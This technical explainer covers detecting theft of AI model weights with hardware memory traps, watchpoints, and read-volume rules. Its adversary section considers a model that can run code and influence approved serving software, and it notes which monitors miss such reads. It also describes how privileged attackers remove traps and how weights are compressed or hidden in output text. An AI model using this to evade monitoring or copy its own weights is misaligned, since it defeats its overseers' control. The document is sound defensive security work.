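# Detecting theft of AI model weights with hardware memory traps

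## Model weights in memory and the steps of a theft

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires during training. Anyone who has the weights and a description of how they fit into layers can run a copy of the model without the developer's filters, logs or account bans. Developers therefore encrypt the stored files. But the chips that serve models today do their arithmetic on unencrypted numbers, so a running model always has an unencrypted copy of its weights somewhere in a machine's memory.

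Hardware memory traps are one possible way to detect someone reading the copy of a model's weights held in memory. A processor can stop a program when it accesses a chosen address or a forbidden region of memory, and hand control to other code. Programmers have long used this mechanism to find bugs, and operating systems rely on it to manage memory. It could also raise an alarm when an unexpected program reads the memory that holds the weights. No AI laboratory appears to have published an account of protecting a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) this way, so the case for the method rests on how the hardware behaves and on related security work.

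*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains that a thief would want the weights more than any other part of an AI system because training a model costs far more than running it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while RAND estimates that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). To run stolen weights, the thief needs only computing power and the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the layers. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because it is small and many employees have to know it. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly by 2024.

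RAND also puts the size of frontier models in the terabytes. For example, a model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte (8 bits), takes up 1 TB. In this example, the weights are split equally across eight accelerators (graphics processors, or GPUs, and similar chips that do the arithmetic). Computers manage memory in fixed blocks called pages, commonly of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes) or 2 MiB (about 2.1 million bytes), and the number of pages matters when placing traps on some of them.

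| | Size | Pages of 4 KiB | Pages of 2 MiB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole example model | 1 TB | about 244 million | about 477,000 |
| Share of one accelerator | 125 GB | about 30.5 million | about 59,600 |

### From storage to the accelerator

The weights are stored as encrypted files on disks or in cloud storage, and the key is kept in a separate key-management system. When someone starts the model, a loading program identifies itself to that system, obtains the key and reads the files into host memory (the memory attached to the server's CPU), where the weights first appear unencrypted.

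Where the decrypted weights appear in memory depends on the set-up. If the disk or file system handles the encryption, the data is decrypted before it reaches the operating system's file cache, and it may stay there long after loading has finished, until the system reuses the space. If the loading program does its own decryption, the cache holds only encrypted data, and the decrypted weights are in the program's private buffers.

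The accelerator then fetches its share by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes memory without the CPU executing any load or store. A copy engine on the accelerator reads the host buffer over the connecting bus and writes the contents into the accelerator's own memory. The loading program then releases its buffers, but this does not erase them. Linux, in its usual configuration, clears a page when it gives the page to the next program, not when the previous program releases it. A server that has run the example model for a week has one full plain copy spread across eight accelerator memories. Its host memory may also contain remnants, or even a second full copy if it has room.

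A trusted execution environment uses hardware to block the host's operating system from accessing a region of memory. This reduces the number of people who can reach the unencrypted copy of the weights, but the computation inside still runs on unencrypted numbers.

### How a read reaches the memory chip

Suppose a program on the CPU reads eight neighbouring weights from host memory. Each weight takes one byte and a load instruction can fetch eight bytes, so one instruction is enough. The instruction specifies a virtual address, say 7F3A40123A48 in hexadecimal. Virtual addresses are private to each program, so the same number in another program refers to a different location or to none. Memory chips respond only to physical addresses, so the CPU has to translate the virtual address into a physical one.

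The CPU translates addresses one page at a time. With 4 KiB pages, the last three digits of the address, A48, give the position inside the page and don't change. The remaining digits are a page number, which the CPU looks up in the page table. This table maps a program's addresses to physical memory, and on common x86-64 processors it is a tree with four levels. The entry at the end of the search contains a physical page number and permission bits, which record whether the page is present, whether the program may write to it, and whether ordinary programs may use it or only the kernel, the core of the operating system. The CPU keeps recently used entries, including their permission bits, in a small cache called the translation lookaside buffer, so most loads skip the search but still go through the permission check.

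If the bits allow the load, the CPU combines the physical page number with A48 and looks for the data in its own caches. If the data isn't there, the CPU sends the request to the memory controller, which converts the physical address into a bank, row and column on a particular chip. The memory returns a block of 64 bytes, and eight of them go to the program. The command that reaches the chip has no field identifying the program that requested the data, so a monitor has to act earlier, while the hardware can still identify the running program, to distinguish a legitimate read from a theft.

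If the bits forbid the load, the CPU gives the program no data and raises a fault, which is one kind of trap. The CPU saves its place in the program, records the address that caused the fault, switches to the kernel and runs a handler that the kernel set up in advance. The handler can end the program, correct the page table and let the load run again, or log an alarm. Most faults are harmless. Operating systems commonly supply the memory behind a page only after a program first tries to access it, and that first access causes a fault.

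Two kinds of trap could guard weights, and both act during a memory access. A guard page has its permission bits set so that any access raises a fault. A watchpoint uses the processor's debug registers, which hold a few addresses for the processor to compare with the address in the instruction.

The kernel can change all of these settings because it runs at a higher privilege level than ordinary programs. Rented cloud machines usually also have a hypervisor above the kernel, which runs several virtual machines on one server and uses its own tables to translate each guest kernel's "physical" addresses into real ones. Code at a higher level can rewrite the tables that confine the levels beneath it, and can map a physical page to a second virtual address with separate permission bits. Ordinary programs therefore cannot remove or bypass a trap that the kernel sets, but whoever controls the kernel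 can remove it, and whoever controls the hypervisor can read the same memory through a separate mapping.

A network card or an accelerator that reads host memory by DMA bypasses the CPU's page tables and debug registers. If the operator has enabled the IOMMU, it checks the device's request against its own tables. Accelerator memory has a separate address space, with page tables that the accelerator's driver manages, and the accelerator's computing units read it without involving the CPU. The CPU can access this memory by requesting a transfer from the copy engine, or through a window that the device opens in the host's physical address space. For the example model, the copy that is always present, the full 1 TB, is in accelerator memory, which CPU traps cover least.

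### Reading, staging and sending

Stealing weights from a running machine takes three steps. The thief first reads the weights out of memory, then saves the copy somewhere convenient, such as a local disk or another server in the same data centre. Finally, the thief moves the copy out of the owner's control over a network or on a physical device. Security engineers use the word exfiltration for moving data out without permission.

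A memory monitor (the traps plus the code that sets and handles them) can detect only the reading step. Staging looks like ordinary disk or network activity, and the original memory may have been idle for days by the time the data is sent out. Other tools, such as limits on outbound traffic, cover the later steps. Reading can be much faster than sending. At 50 GB per second, which is within reach of current server buses, an accelerator could transfer its 125 GB share in two and a half seconds, and eight could do so in parallel. Sending the full 1 TB over a link of one gigabit per second takes about two and a quarter hours. An alarm at the reading step might therefore come hours before the copy is complete elsewhere, which is the main advantage of monitoring memory.

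A thief can compress the weights to send less data, but every weight in the stolen copy must still be read from memory, because a program cannot compress numbers it has not read.

Some thefts don't involve reading the memory of a serving machine. RAND lists 38 ways to attack weights, in nine categories, including finding another, less secure copy of the data, and distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers. Someone who obtains the stored files and their key can also decrypt them on another computer. Traps on the serving machine would correctly report nothing in these cases, because no forbidden read takes place there.

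### What a memory copy yields

A raw copy of a computer's memory mixes programs, caches and leftover data. The best evidence on whether a thief could extract a working model from it comes from forensic research. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann et al., 2024) presents a tool for investigators who need to examine a model after an accident or an attack. Its motivating case is a self-driving car that has kept learning since it left the factory, then misreads a traffic sign and crashes. No stored file matches the model that was running at the time of the crash, so the investigator has to recover it from the car's memory.

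The tool takes two memory images, one of main memory and one of GPU memory. In main memory, it locates the Python program that was running the model and searches its live objects until it finds one with the structure of a neural network. From there it collects each layer's name, its dimensions and the address of its weights. Many of those addresses point into GPU memory, where the researchers found plain buffers of numbers, one after another, with no markings to show where one layer stops and the next begins. All the information about the layers' structure was in main memory. The tool combines this information with the weights, discards stale objects and loads the result into a new program on the investigator's machine.

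Oygenblik and colleagues tested the tool on 30 models, covering five types of model, each built in three versions of two popular software frameworks (TensorFlow and PyTorch). The tool recovered every weight of all 30, and each rebuilt model scored exactly as the original had on the test data. The largest, an image classifier with 94.6 million weights, was right 97.3% of the time before and after. The team also took ten snapshots, five minutes apart, of two models during training, and recovered the model from every snapshot.

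Recovery took between 74 seconds and almost six hours, and the time depended little on the number of weights. In one version of TensorFlow, a language model with 2.8 million weights took slightly longer than the classifier with 94.6 million. Most of the effort seems to go into sorting out the framework's objects. The attacker does this work on a copy, on another machine, without reading the original memory again, so a trap could fire only while the image is being taken.

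It is unclear how far this carries over to a frontier model. The example model is more than ten thousand times larger than the biggest one in the study, and it is spread over eight accelerators, while the test machine had a single consumer graphics card. The researchers also assumed standard frameworks that nobody had tried to disguise, and they acknowledge that a complete redesign of the GPU software could defeat their tool. A large laboratory may well run custom serving software, but an insider there may already know it, and RAND notes that an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The study shows that ordinary frameworks leave the weights in memory exact and complete, along with the information needed to locate them, and a larger model would not obviously change that. However, the study does not establish that anyone could rebuild a trillion-weight model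 from a memory image.

### Security levels and where the laboratories stand

Discussions of weight theft usually refer to the five security levels in RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with more than thirty security and AI experts. Each level is defined by the attackers a system can probably withstand. Level 1 stops amateurs, Level 2 stops most professionals looking for an easy target, and Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. A Level 4 system withstands most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, and a Level 5 system could plausibly withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Encryption of stored weights begins at Level 1, on a best-effort basis. Hardware protection for weights in use begins only at Level 4, with confidential computing, which runs workloads inside trusted execution environments. In mid-2024,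 RAND judged that this technology was not yet ready for production. In announcing the study, RAND (2024) listed it among seven priority measures, none of them in wide use, that laboratories could put in place within a year.

The guidance has since become more detailed. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls, adapted from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, against 31 of the more feasible lines of attack. It estimates that an organisation could introduce the controls in six to 12 months. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) began drafting a standard for Level 5, the top of the scale, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The 2024 study had called that level impossible at the time, but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology is now enough to build a Level 5 facility,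 at least for running models that have finished training. This argument concerns purpose-built sites with strict partitions and one-way data links, so it may not hold for the data centres that laboratories already use.

The Financial Times has reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, are at or just below Level 3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the rating came from two unnamed people and Reuters could not verify it. The rating describes how well the companies could resist an attack and is not evidence that anyone has stolen their weights. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Gupta reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. OpenAI replied that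 it protects its models with several layers of defence, according to *OpenAI και Anthropic*, from the Greek outlet Newsit.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claims protection only against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, and excludes sophisticated insiders and states with previously unknown attack methods, as the security blog rud.is explains in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the higher standard. Since RAND's Level 3 includes insiders, the exclusion is at least consistent with a rating slightly below Level 3, although neither document specifies how sophisticated an insider must be for the two definitions to differ.

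The same report lists ten controls that protect the weights, including two-person approval for access, a list of permitted programs, limits on outbound bandwidth and central monitoring for anomalies. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten. The list, as rud.is gives it, does not include traps on reads of the memory that holds the weights.

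## Deciding which reads are unauthorised

Serving a model consists largely of reading its weights, so a trap on those weights would fire constantly during normal operation. To produce a token, the accelerator multiplies the numbers that represent the text by one weight matrix after another, fetching each matrix from its memory. *ForgeMegakernel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that every byte of the weights crosses the memory bus once per token. A thief's program reads the same addresses and receives the same bytes. Permission bits don't settle which reads are unauthorised either, since they record which programs may read a page, not what a program does with the data afterwards. The owner of the weights has to decide who may read them, when and how much, and a monitor can only check reads against that decision.

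### How often a trap would fire

A dense model uses all of its weights for every token. Servers process requests in batches, and each step of the model adds one token to every request in the batch. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) treats a dense model as reading all of its weights from memory once per step, however many requests share the batch. At 50 steps a second, each user would get 50 tokens a second, which *SlimWise* (Park, Jeun and colleagues, 2026) uses as a service target. A trap on a single weight would then fire 50 times a second, or 4.32 million times a day. With a trap on each 2 MiB page of the example model, the monitor would have to handle almost 24 million events a second.

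The example model might run more slowly if it were dense. At 50 steps a second, each accelerator would have to read 6.25 TB per second, but the H100 chip that Li and colleagues used has a peak bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second, enough for about 27 steps a second. That would still cause 2.3 million traps a day on one weight.

If the monitor wrongly flags one legitimate read in a million, one trapped weight produces about four false alarms a day at 50 steps a second. If a thief copies the model once a year, there are 1.58 billion legitimate reads of that weight for each read by the thief. The false-alarm rate would have to be below one in 1.58 billion for an alarm to be more likely to mean theft than a mistake.

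Mixture-of-experts models change these numbers, though less than one might expect. They divide much of each layer into blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. If a layer has m experts and each token uses k, the chance that one token skips a given expert is 1 − k/m. A batch of B tokens all skip it with probability (1 − k/m)^B, so the expected share of experts that the accelerator reads in a step is

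1 − (1 − k/m)^B

The formula assumes that tokens are spread evenly and independently across experts. Park and colleagues tested a model that uses 8 of 256 experts per token. With one request in the batch, the accelerator reads about 3% of the experts per step, and a trap on an average expert weight fires some 135,000 times a day. With 64 requests, the formula gives 87%, but Park and colleagues measured about 75% because real tokens use some experts more than others. At that rate, the trap still fires more than three million times a day. At their largest batch, the accelerator read nearly all the experts. *XShare* (2026) reports higher use, with 62% of experts active at a batch size of 32 and 95% at 64. A busy mixture-of-experts server therefore reads its weights almost as often as a dense one does, and it reads the layers that all tokens share at every step, whatever the batch size.

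Some memory addresses do go unread for long periods. Li and colleagues point out that generating a token requires only a few rows of the embedding table, which holds one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The row for an obscure word might go unread for days, until a user types that word. Any copy of the weights left in host memory after loading is read even less often because it isn't used to answer requests, so a read of it is much more suspicious than a read of the working copy.

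### The legitimate readers

Inference is only one of several reasons to read the weights.

| Reader | When it reads | How it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Loading program | At start-up and after a restart | Reads host memory in bulk and sends each accelerator its share |
| Inference kernels (the programs that run on the accelerator) | At every step | Read accelerator memory continuously |
| Checkpointing tool | On a schedule or before maintenance | Copies the whole state of a running job |
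| Weight updates during training | After a training step, or several | Send new weights from the training machines to the serving machines |
| Interpretability tools, which researchers use to study a model's inner workings | During a research session | Read selected layers at irregular times |
| Crash dump | After a failure, or when an engineer asks for one | Writes memory to a file |
| Machine migration | When the operator moves a job to another server | Copies all of the job's memory |

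Several of these reads differ from theft only in purpose. NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing* documents a call that can map all of one process's GPU memory onto the GPUs of a second process, which can then copy it to storage of its choice. The alternative, moving the contents into host memory, creates a new unencrypted copy there. *CRIUgpu* (2025) combines GPU and CPU state in a single snapshot, and its tests include language model training jobs. The serving program vLLM (2026) accepts new weights after each training step or batch of steps, so full transfers of the model are routine during some kinds of training.

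An owner can shorten the list of authorised reads by limiting what crash dumps save. vLLM's *CUDA Core Dump* (2025) explains that a dump saves everything in GPU memory by default, which can mean hundreds of gigabytes for a large model. Engineers can set it to leave that memory out, so that no dump on the server should contain weights, though they lose some evidence about the crash. RAND's recommendation to run regular integrity checks lengthens the list, because a program has to read the weights to check them.

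Scheduling helps with the remaining readers. If two-person approvals like Anthropic's also covered checkpoints and migrations, a monitor could check each bulk read against an approved job, including its scheduled time and expected size. An unapproved checkpoint would then count as an incident even if the tool that made it was genuine.

### Rules that avoid judging every read

The simplest rule, the forbidden-address rule, flags any read of an address that nobody has a reason to read. The owner could place a decoy page among the weights that no calculation uses. The hardware has to report only the address, although the process and the time would help an investigator. Security teams already use this idea for files. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* proposes leaving a model file where authorised users are unlikely to open it, with code inside that sends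 an alert when someone loads it. NVIDIA expects few false positives from well-placed canaries. In memory, false alarms would typically come from legitimate tools that copy whole regions regardless of content, such as those used for checkpoints or migrations. The rule misses a thief who copies only the real weights, so its value depends on how hard it is to tell the decoys from the real weights.

A reader rule classifies each read by the program or device that made it. The hardware or kernel must report the address being read and the process, or the device if the read arrives by DMA. With the address of the instruction, the rule can also distinguish the inference code from a plug-in running in the same process. Thistle's *Linux Memory Protection* describes a preventive version for models on devices outside the data centre, in which a kernel module holds the decrypted weights in a buffer and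 gives read access only to programs with a valid signature. Thistle cautions that a privileged attacker can bypass the check entirely unless the owner also locks down the rest of the system. False alarms tend to follow changes, such as when someone installs a new version of the serving program before updating the list of approved programs, or when an engineer attaches a debugger during an outage. The rule also cannot detect an approved program reading the weights for an unapproved purpose.

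The third approach is a volume rule, which flags reads at the wrong time or in the wrong amount. A loading program would break the rule if it read the weights two days after start-up with no restart on record, and so would a transfer of 125 GB from one accelerator to the host. The monitor needs the time of each read and a running count of bytes for each process or device. Counters on the accelerator's copy engine would suit this rule better than traps, which report single accesses. Anthropic's bandwidth limits apply a similar rule at the network. According to *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the company's security systems can block traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is sending weights out.

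Innocent transfers can be just as large. While a model answers a request, it keeps a cache of intermediate results for the text so far. *BOOST* (2026) puts this cache at 1 GB per user for DeepSeek R1 with a context of 32,000 tokens. Some operators process prompts on one group of machines, then send the cache to another group that generates the answers. For a model like R1, sending the caches for 125 conversations of that length would move as much data as one accelerator's share of the example model. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue that anomalies are easier to spot on an inference server because it does one predictable job, but that its load varies so much that a theft could go unnoticed among normal fluctuations.

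Counting bytes at the memory has an advantage over counting them at the network, because a thief can compress the weights before sending them but must first read them in full. Brown and colleagues compressed a language model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. After further training, it scored 54.9% on a standard multiple-choice test, against 56.5% for the original. If the same rate held for the example model, the thief would send about 144 GB out of the building but would still have to read the full 1 TB.

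*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for bulk retrieval of stored weight files together with a matching spike in outbound traffic. A memory monitor could likewise require both signals before raising an alarm, which would rule out most checkpoints because they normally stay inside the data centre. But waiting for the network traffic would delay the alarm and lose the early warning that makes memory monitoring attractive.

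### False alarms over months

A threshold that looks strict for one check can still cause false alarms over a year. If a daily volume check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 97%.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, address this for a different channel, in which a compromised server hides pieces of the weights in its choice of words. A trusted server repeats each request and records where the answers disagree. Their monitor keeps a running score that begins at 1. After each response it multiplies the score by

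1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if a suspicious event occurred and 0 otherwise, q is an upper estimate of how often the event occurs in innocent traffic, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor fixes before it checks the response. With q at 1% and λ at 10, an event multiplies the score by 10.9 and a quiet response multiplies it by 0.9. Because q is an upper estimate, these factors average at most 1 in innocent traffic, so the score does not tend to grow. Three events close together push it past 200. Such a score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 by accident, no matter how long the monitor runs. The researchers allow another 0.5% for errors in estimating q, which brings the total chance of a false alarm to at most 1%.

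In tests, a simpler rule that raised an alarm at the first dangerous-looking token gave false alarms in all 1,000 resampled streams of innocent traffic and missed every attack by a thief who did not know the server's random seed. The running score caught all of those attacks with no false alarms, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. It did much worse against thieves who knew the seed, particularly on the two mixture-of-experts models.

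A memory monitor could keep the same kind of score for, say, hours in which transfers to the host exceed a limit, though nobody appears to have tried this. The guarantee also holds only while the workload and software stay as they were during calibration, so a new version of the serving program could require estimating q again.

### Four adversaries

What a rule can detect depends on what the thief controls during the read. If the thief controls only an ordinary process without administrator rights, such as a compromised logging program, the kernel's permission checks should already stop it from reading the weights, so a trap serves mainly to reveal the attempt.

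An administrator with root access to the serving machine's operating system can start approved programs, edit the list of approved readers or remove the traps. Brown and colleagues consider a thief who has already compromised the server and reached the unencrypted weights. Such a thief may have similar powers. An ordinary process that exploits a kernel flaw also gains such powers.

An attacker who controls the hypervisor or the hardware, such as a cloud provider's employee or someone with physical access to the server, works from outside the operating system. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes related attackers who read raw memory or bus traffic through another machine, another GPU on the same interconnect, or a probe on the bus. None of them needs to run a program that the serving machine's kernel could identify.

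The remaining case is a model that can run code. An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* listed a model's escape during internal use as a separate danger from theft of the model. If the model's code runs in a sandbox (a restricted environment for untrusted programs), that code has the powers of an ordinary process. If the model also helped write the serving software, unauthorised reads may come from an approved program.

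Better statistics do little against an adversary who controls the measurements. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports a classifier that distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, using GPU counters sampled once a second. It also notes that someone with enough software privilege can return forged values. The table assumes that the monitor runs in the serving machine's operating system, with no extra protection.

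| | Ordinary process | Administrator | Holder of hypervisor or hardware | Model that can run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden address | Detects any read that touches a decoy | Detects only while the traps remain in place | Misses reads from outside the operating system | Detects any read that touches a decoy, even from approved code |
| Reader | Detects any read by an unapproved program | Misses reads by approved programs, or after a change to the list | Misses reads from outside the operating system | Detects a separate program, misses approved code that the model has influenced |
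| Time or volume | Detects a bulk copy above the limit | Detects only if the counters remain honest | Misses the read, though network counters elsewhere may show the transfer | Detects a bulk copy above the limit, misses one that resembles normal work |

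## Setting watchpoints and address-compare traps

The forbidden-address rule needs hardware that can report a read of one chosen address, and nearly all modern processors have it. Programmers use this hardware to set watchpoints when debugging, for example to find the instruction that keeps giving a variable a wrong value. A kernel could set watchpoints on a few weights, or on a decoy placed among them.

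A watchpoint doesn't slow down reads that don't match it, because the processor compares addresses while it does its normal work. But watchpoints rely on a limited supply of registers, as Llorente-Vazquez, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues (2025) note in *Unveiling Dynamic Binary Instrumentation Techniques*, a comparison of methods for observing a running program. The number of these registers depends heavily on the processor.

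### An x86 watchpoint, step by step

The x86-64 processors from Intel and AMD that many servers use have four debug registers for addresses (DR0 to DR3), a control register (DR7) and a status register (DR6). Only code at the CPU's highest privilege level, normally the kernel, can write to them. Suppose the kernel has to watch eight neighbouring weights in host memory, starting at the virtual address 7F3A40123A48.

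The kernel first writes this address to DR0. The processor compares DR0 with virtual addresses, before translating them into physical ones, so the address in DR0 applies only to the program that holds the weights. The kernel must therefore load the register when it switches to that program and clear it when it switches away. A read of the same physical memory through a different virtual address doesn't trigger the trap.

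Next, the kernel fills in DR7, which holds the settings for all four watchpoints. Three fields control the one in DR0.

| Field of DR7 | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bits 0 and 1 | Bit 1 on | Turns on the watchpoint in DR0 |
| Bits 16 and 17 | 11 | Watches both reads and writes |
| Bits 18 and 19 | 10 | Watches eight bytes |

Bit 10 is always on, so the whole register holds the value B0402 in hexadecimal.

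The processor can also trap writes alone, instruction execution, or input and output, but it cannot trap reads alone. This matters less for weights than for most data, because normally nothing writes to them after loading unless the model is still in training. A watchpoint can cover one, two, four or eight bytes, and its address must be a multiple of that length. The address in this example ends in hexadecimal 48, which is 72 in decimal, so it is a multiple of eight.

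Each hardware thread has its own set of debug registers, so the kernel has to repeat the settings on every thread where the guarded program might run. On a server with 128 hardware threads, watching the same four addresses on all of them takes 512 registers.

When a program reads the weights, the processor checks whether the load overlaps the watched bytes. Reading even one of the eight watched weights triggers a debug exception. The processor raises the exception only after the instruction has finished and the program has the data. A watchpoint can therefore report a read but can't prevent it, though losing eight weights out of a trillion hardly matters.

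The processor then saves the address of the next instruction and starts the kernel's handler, which reads DR6 to find the cause. The lowest four bits of DR6 correspond to the four address registers. The processor can set one of these bits even for a watchpoint that is turned off, so the handler also has to check DR7. The handler then has to clear DR6, since the processor doesn't.

The handler can now collect most of what an investigator would want. It can read the watched address from DR0 and get the time and the running process from the kernel. Identifying the exact instruction that triggered the trap is harder. The saved instruction pointer usually points just past it, but x86 instructions are one to 15 bytes long, so the handler may have to consider several possible starting points. DR6 also doesn't record whether the access was a read or a write.

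If the kernel lets the program continue, the watchpoint stays on, but a program that copies memory from start to finish passes the watched bytes only once. Each watchpoint therefore produces only one alarm per copy, or a handful if the program copies a byte at a time. If the monitor dismisses the first alarm as noise and waits for more, it may miss the copy.

### What four watchpoints cover

Four watchpoints of eight bytes each cover 32 bytes. The example model has 10^12 bytes, so the covered share is

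32 / 10^12 = 3.2 × 10^−11

or about one weight in 31 billion.

Watchpoints can still detect theft despite this small coverage, because a thief needs more than a few random weights. A program that reads the entire terabyte through the watched virtual addresses will read all 32 bytes and set off all four watchpoints. If the watchpoints are evenly spaced, the handler can also estimate the speed of the copy from the time between alarms. At 50 GB per second, for example, the alarms would come five seconds apart.

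Partial copies are a bigger problem. If host memory holds the weights in eight blocks, one for each accelerator, four watchpoints leave at least four blocks unwatched. A program could read 125 GB from one of those blocks without triggering an alarm. Debuggers also use the same four registers, so an engineer investigating an unrelated fault may need some of them.

AMD's recent x86 processors can cover much more. Their additional mask registers make the processor ignore some of the low-order bits of a watched address, so one watchpoint matches a whole block of memory. The masks are 32 bits wide, which in principle allows blocks of up to 4 GiB (about 4.3 GB). Four such blocks would cover about 17 GB, or 1.7% of the example model.

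Llorente-Vazquez and colleagues rate debug registers as fully capable of observing accesses to a single address but only partly capable of observing accesses to a range of addresses. They rate page faults, the mechanism behind guard pages, the other way round. In their assessment, neither technique can observe accesses to all of memory.

### Ranges and conditions on other processors

Arm's processors for servers and phones have between two and 16 watchpoints per core, commonly four. Each can cover a few bytes, or a block of up to 2 GiB whose size is a power of two and whose starting address is a multiple of that size. Software can restrict a watchpoint to reads and link it to a test of which process or virtual machine is running. With that link, the kernel doesn't have to swap addresses in and out as it switches between programs, as it does on x86.

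Arm's microcontrollers, the small chips in devices such as smart locks, use a different debug unit. It compares each access against an address range, and software can choose to watch only reads. In the older version, a single comparator holds a base address and a mask that sets the size of the range. In a later version, two neighbouring comparators hold the lower and upper bounds, so the size doesn't have to be a power of two. The test board in *Fast Execute-Only Memory for Embedded Systems* (Shen, Dharsee and Criswell, 2020) had four comparators of the older kind, each limited to 32 KB.

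IBM's POWER servers continue the PowerPC line, which Llorente-Vazquez and colleagues single out for supporting address ranges. POWER8 and POWER9 processors have one data watchpoint per hardware thread, and POWER10 has two. Each watchpoint can cover up to 512 bytes and can trigger on reads alone. On early POWER9 chips, a watchpoint on certain kinds of device memory could crash the machine, so Linux disabled the feature on those chips.

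RISC-V, an open instruction set that any chipmaker may use, has the most flexible design. The organisation behind it, RISC-V (2025), ratified version 1.0 of its debug specification that February. The chapter on watchpoints, RISC-V's *Sdtrig (ISA Extension)*, calls them triggers. A trigger can watch loads without stores, and can test whether an address is equal to a stored value, below it, or greater than or equal to it. Two triggers can be chained to fire only if the same instruction satisfies both conditions. If one tests for addresses at or above the start of a range and the other for addresses below its end, the pair can cover a range of any size, including the whole terabyte.

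A chain can also combine an address test with a test of the program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction. The hardware could then ignore reads by approved code without running a handler. Software can further restrict a trigger to one virtual machine or privilege level.

The specification suggests that triggers on load addresses fire before the instruction completes. The handler would then receive the instruction's exact address, and the program wouldn't get the data. But the same instruction runs again when the program resumes, so the handler has to keep it from setting off the trigger a second time.

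The specification also describes triggers that test the value a program loads. A watchpoint on the contents of the weights would still work if a program read them through another virtual address or read a second copy. The example model contains 125 billion groups of eight weights. If their bits were random, the 64-bit value of a given group would have less than a one in 100 million chance of also appearing elsewhere in the model. Real weights are less random, so the owner would have to check that the chosen value was unusual.

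Actual RISC-V chips offer far less, because almost all of these features are optional. In *DeTRAP*, Richter, Zhou and Criswell (2024) wrote that they knew of no chip that could test loaded values. SiFive's FU540 and FU740 processors have only two triggers per hardware thread, while its smaller FE310 microcontroller has eight. Many chips allow at most two triggers in a chain.

| Processor | Watchpoints per hardware thread | Largest range | Reads alone? | Can also test the instruction's address? | Combined coverage |
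|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel x86-64 | 4 | 8 bytes | No | No | 32 bytes |
| Recent AMD x86-64 | 4 | 4 GiB | No | No | 17 GB |
| Arm server or phone | 2 to 16, commonly 4 | 2 GiB | Yes | No, but can test the process | 8.6 GB with four |
| Arm microcontroller (Shen and colleagues' board) | 4 | 32 KB | Yes | No | 128 KB |
| IBM POWER10 | 2 | 512 bytes | Yes | No | 1,024 bytes |
| RISC-V | 2 to 8 on the SiFive chips | Any size with two triggers, if the chip supports it | Optional | Optional | Up to all of memory |

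Some RISC-V trigger features are optional. If software requests a trigger that a chip doesn't support, the chip may store a different, supported setting instead of raising an error, and that setting may simply be a disabled trigger. The RISC-V specification therefore requires software to read back what it wrote, unless the chip's supported features are already known. Some chips also can't observe every detail of every access, and the specification lets them fire a trigger when they can't determine whether it matched. According to the specification, this can cause an unusable number of false positives.

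Larger ranges also bring back the problem of legitimate reads, because a watchpoint over a whole idle copy of the weights fires whenever an authorised tool reads any part of it. Two research systems that use debug hardware for security show how to handle this, one by moving the legitimate reads elsewhere and the other by checking which code made the access.

### Execute-only memory

Shen and colleagues built PicoXOM to protect a program's code from being read. Many small devices contain proprietary software and have flaws that let a remote attacker read arbitrary memory. The attacker may want to copy the software, or to find where its instructions are to plan a further attack. Execute-only memory prevents this by letting the processor run the instructions but not letting any program read them as data. The memory protection unit in the Arm microcontrollers that Shen and colleagues used can't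 enforce this rule, because it treats any executable region as readable.

PicoXOM uses the debug unit to detect reads of code. When the device starts, PicoXOM sets a comparator to match reads from the region that holds the code and enables the exception that a match raises. The processor fetches instructions through a separate path that the comparator doesn't monitor, so running the code doesn't set off the trap, but loading the same bytes as data does.

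Ordinary programs break this rule, however, because compilers often place constants among the instructions, and the program has to load them. Shen and colleagues changed the compiler to build these constants into the instructions themselves and to replace tables of jump destinations with ordinary branches. No legitimate load then touches the guarded region, so any trap indicates a violation.

The attacker might also use a memory flaw to rewrite the debug registers, which on these chips are part of the normal address space. PicoXOM can prevent this by running the application without special privileges, so that the hardware blocks access to the registers, or by using two comparators to trap writes to them. On the test board, the first option leaves all four comparators free to protect up to 128 KB of code. The second leaves two, which can protect up to 64 KB.

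Shen and colleagues tested PicoXOM on 42 programs from one benchmark suite, nine from another and five realistic applications, including a simulated smart lock. The programs ran 0.33% slower on average and 7.48% slower in the worst case. Their code grew by 5.89%, mainly because of the relocated constants. An earlier system for the same kind of chip replaced most load instructions with a restricted type and slowed programs by 7.3%.

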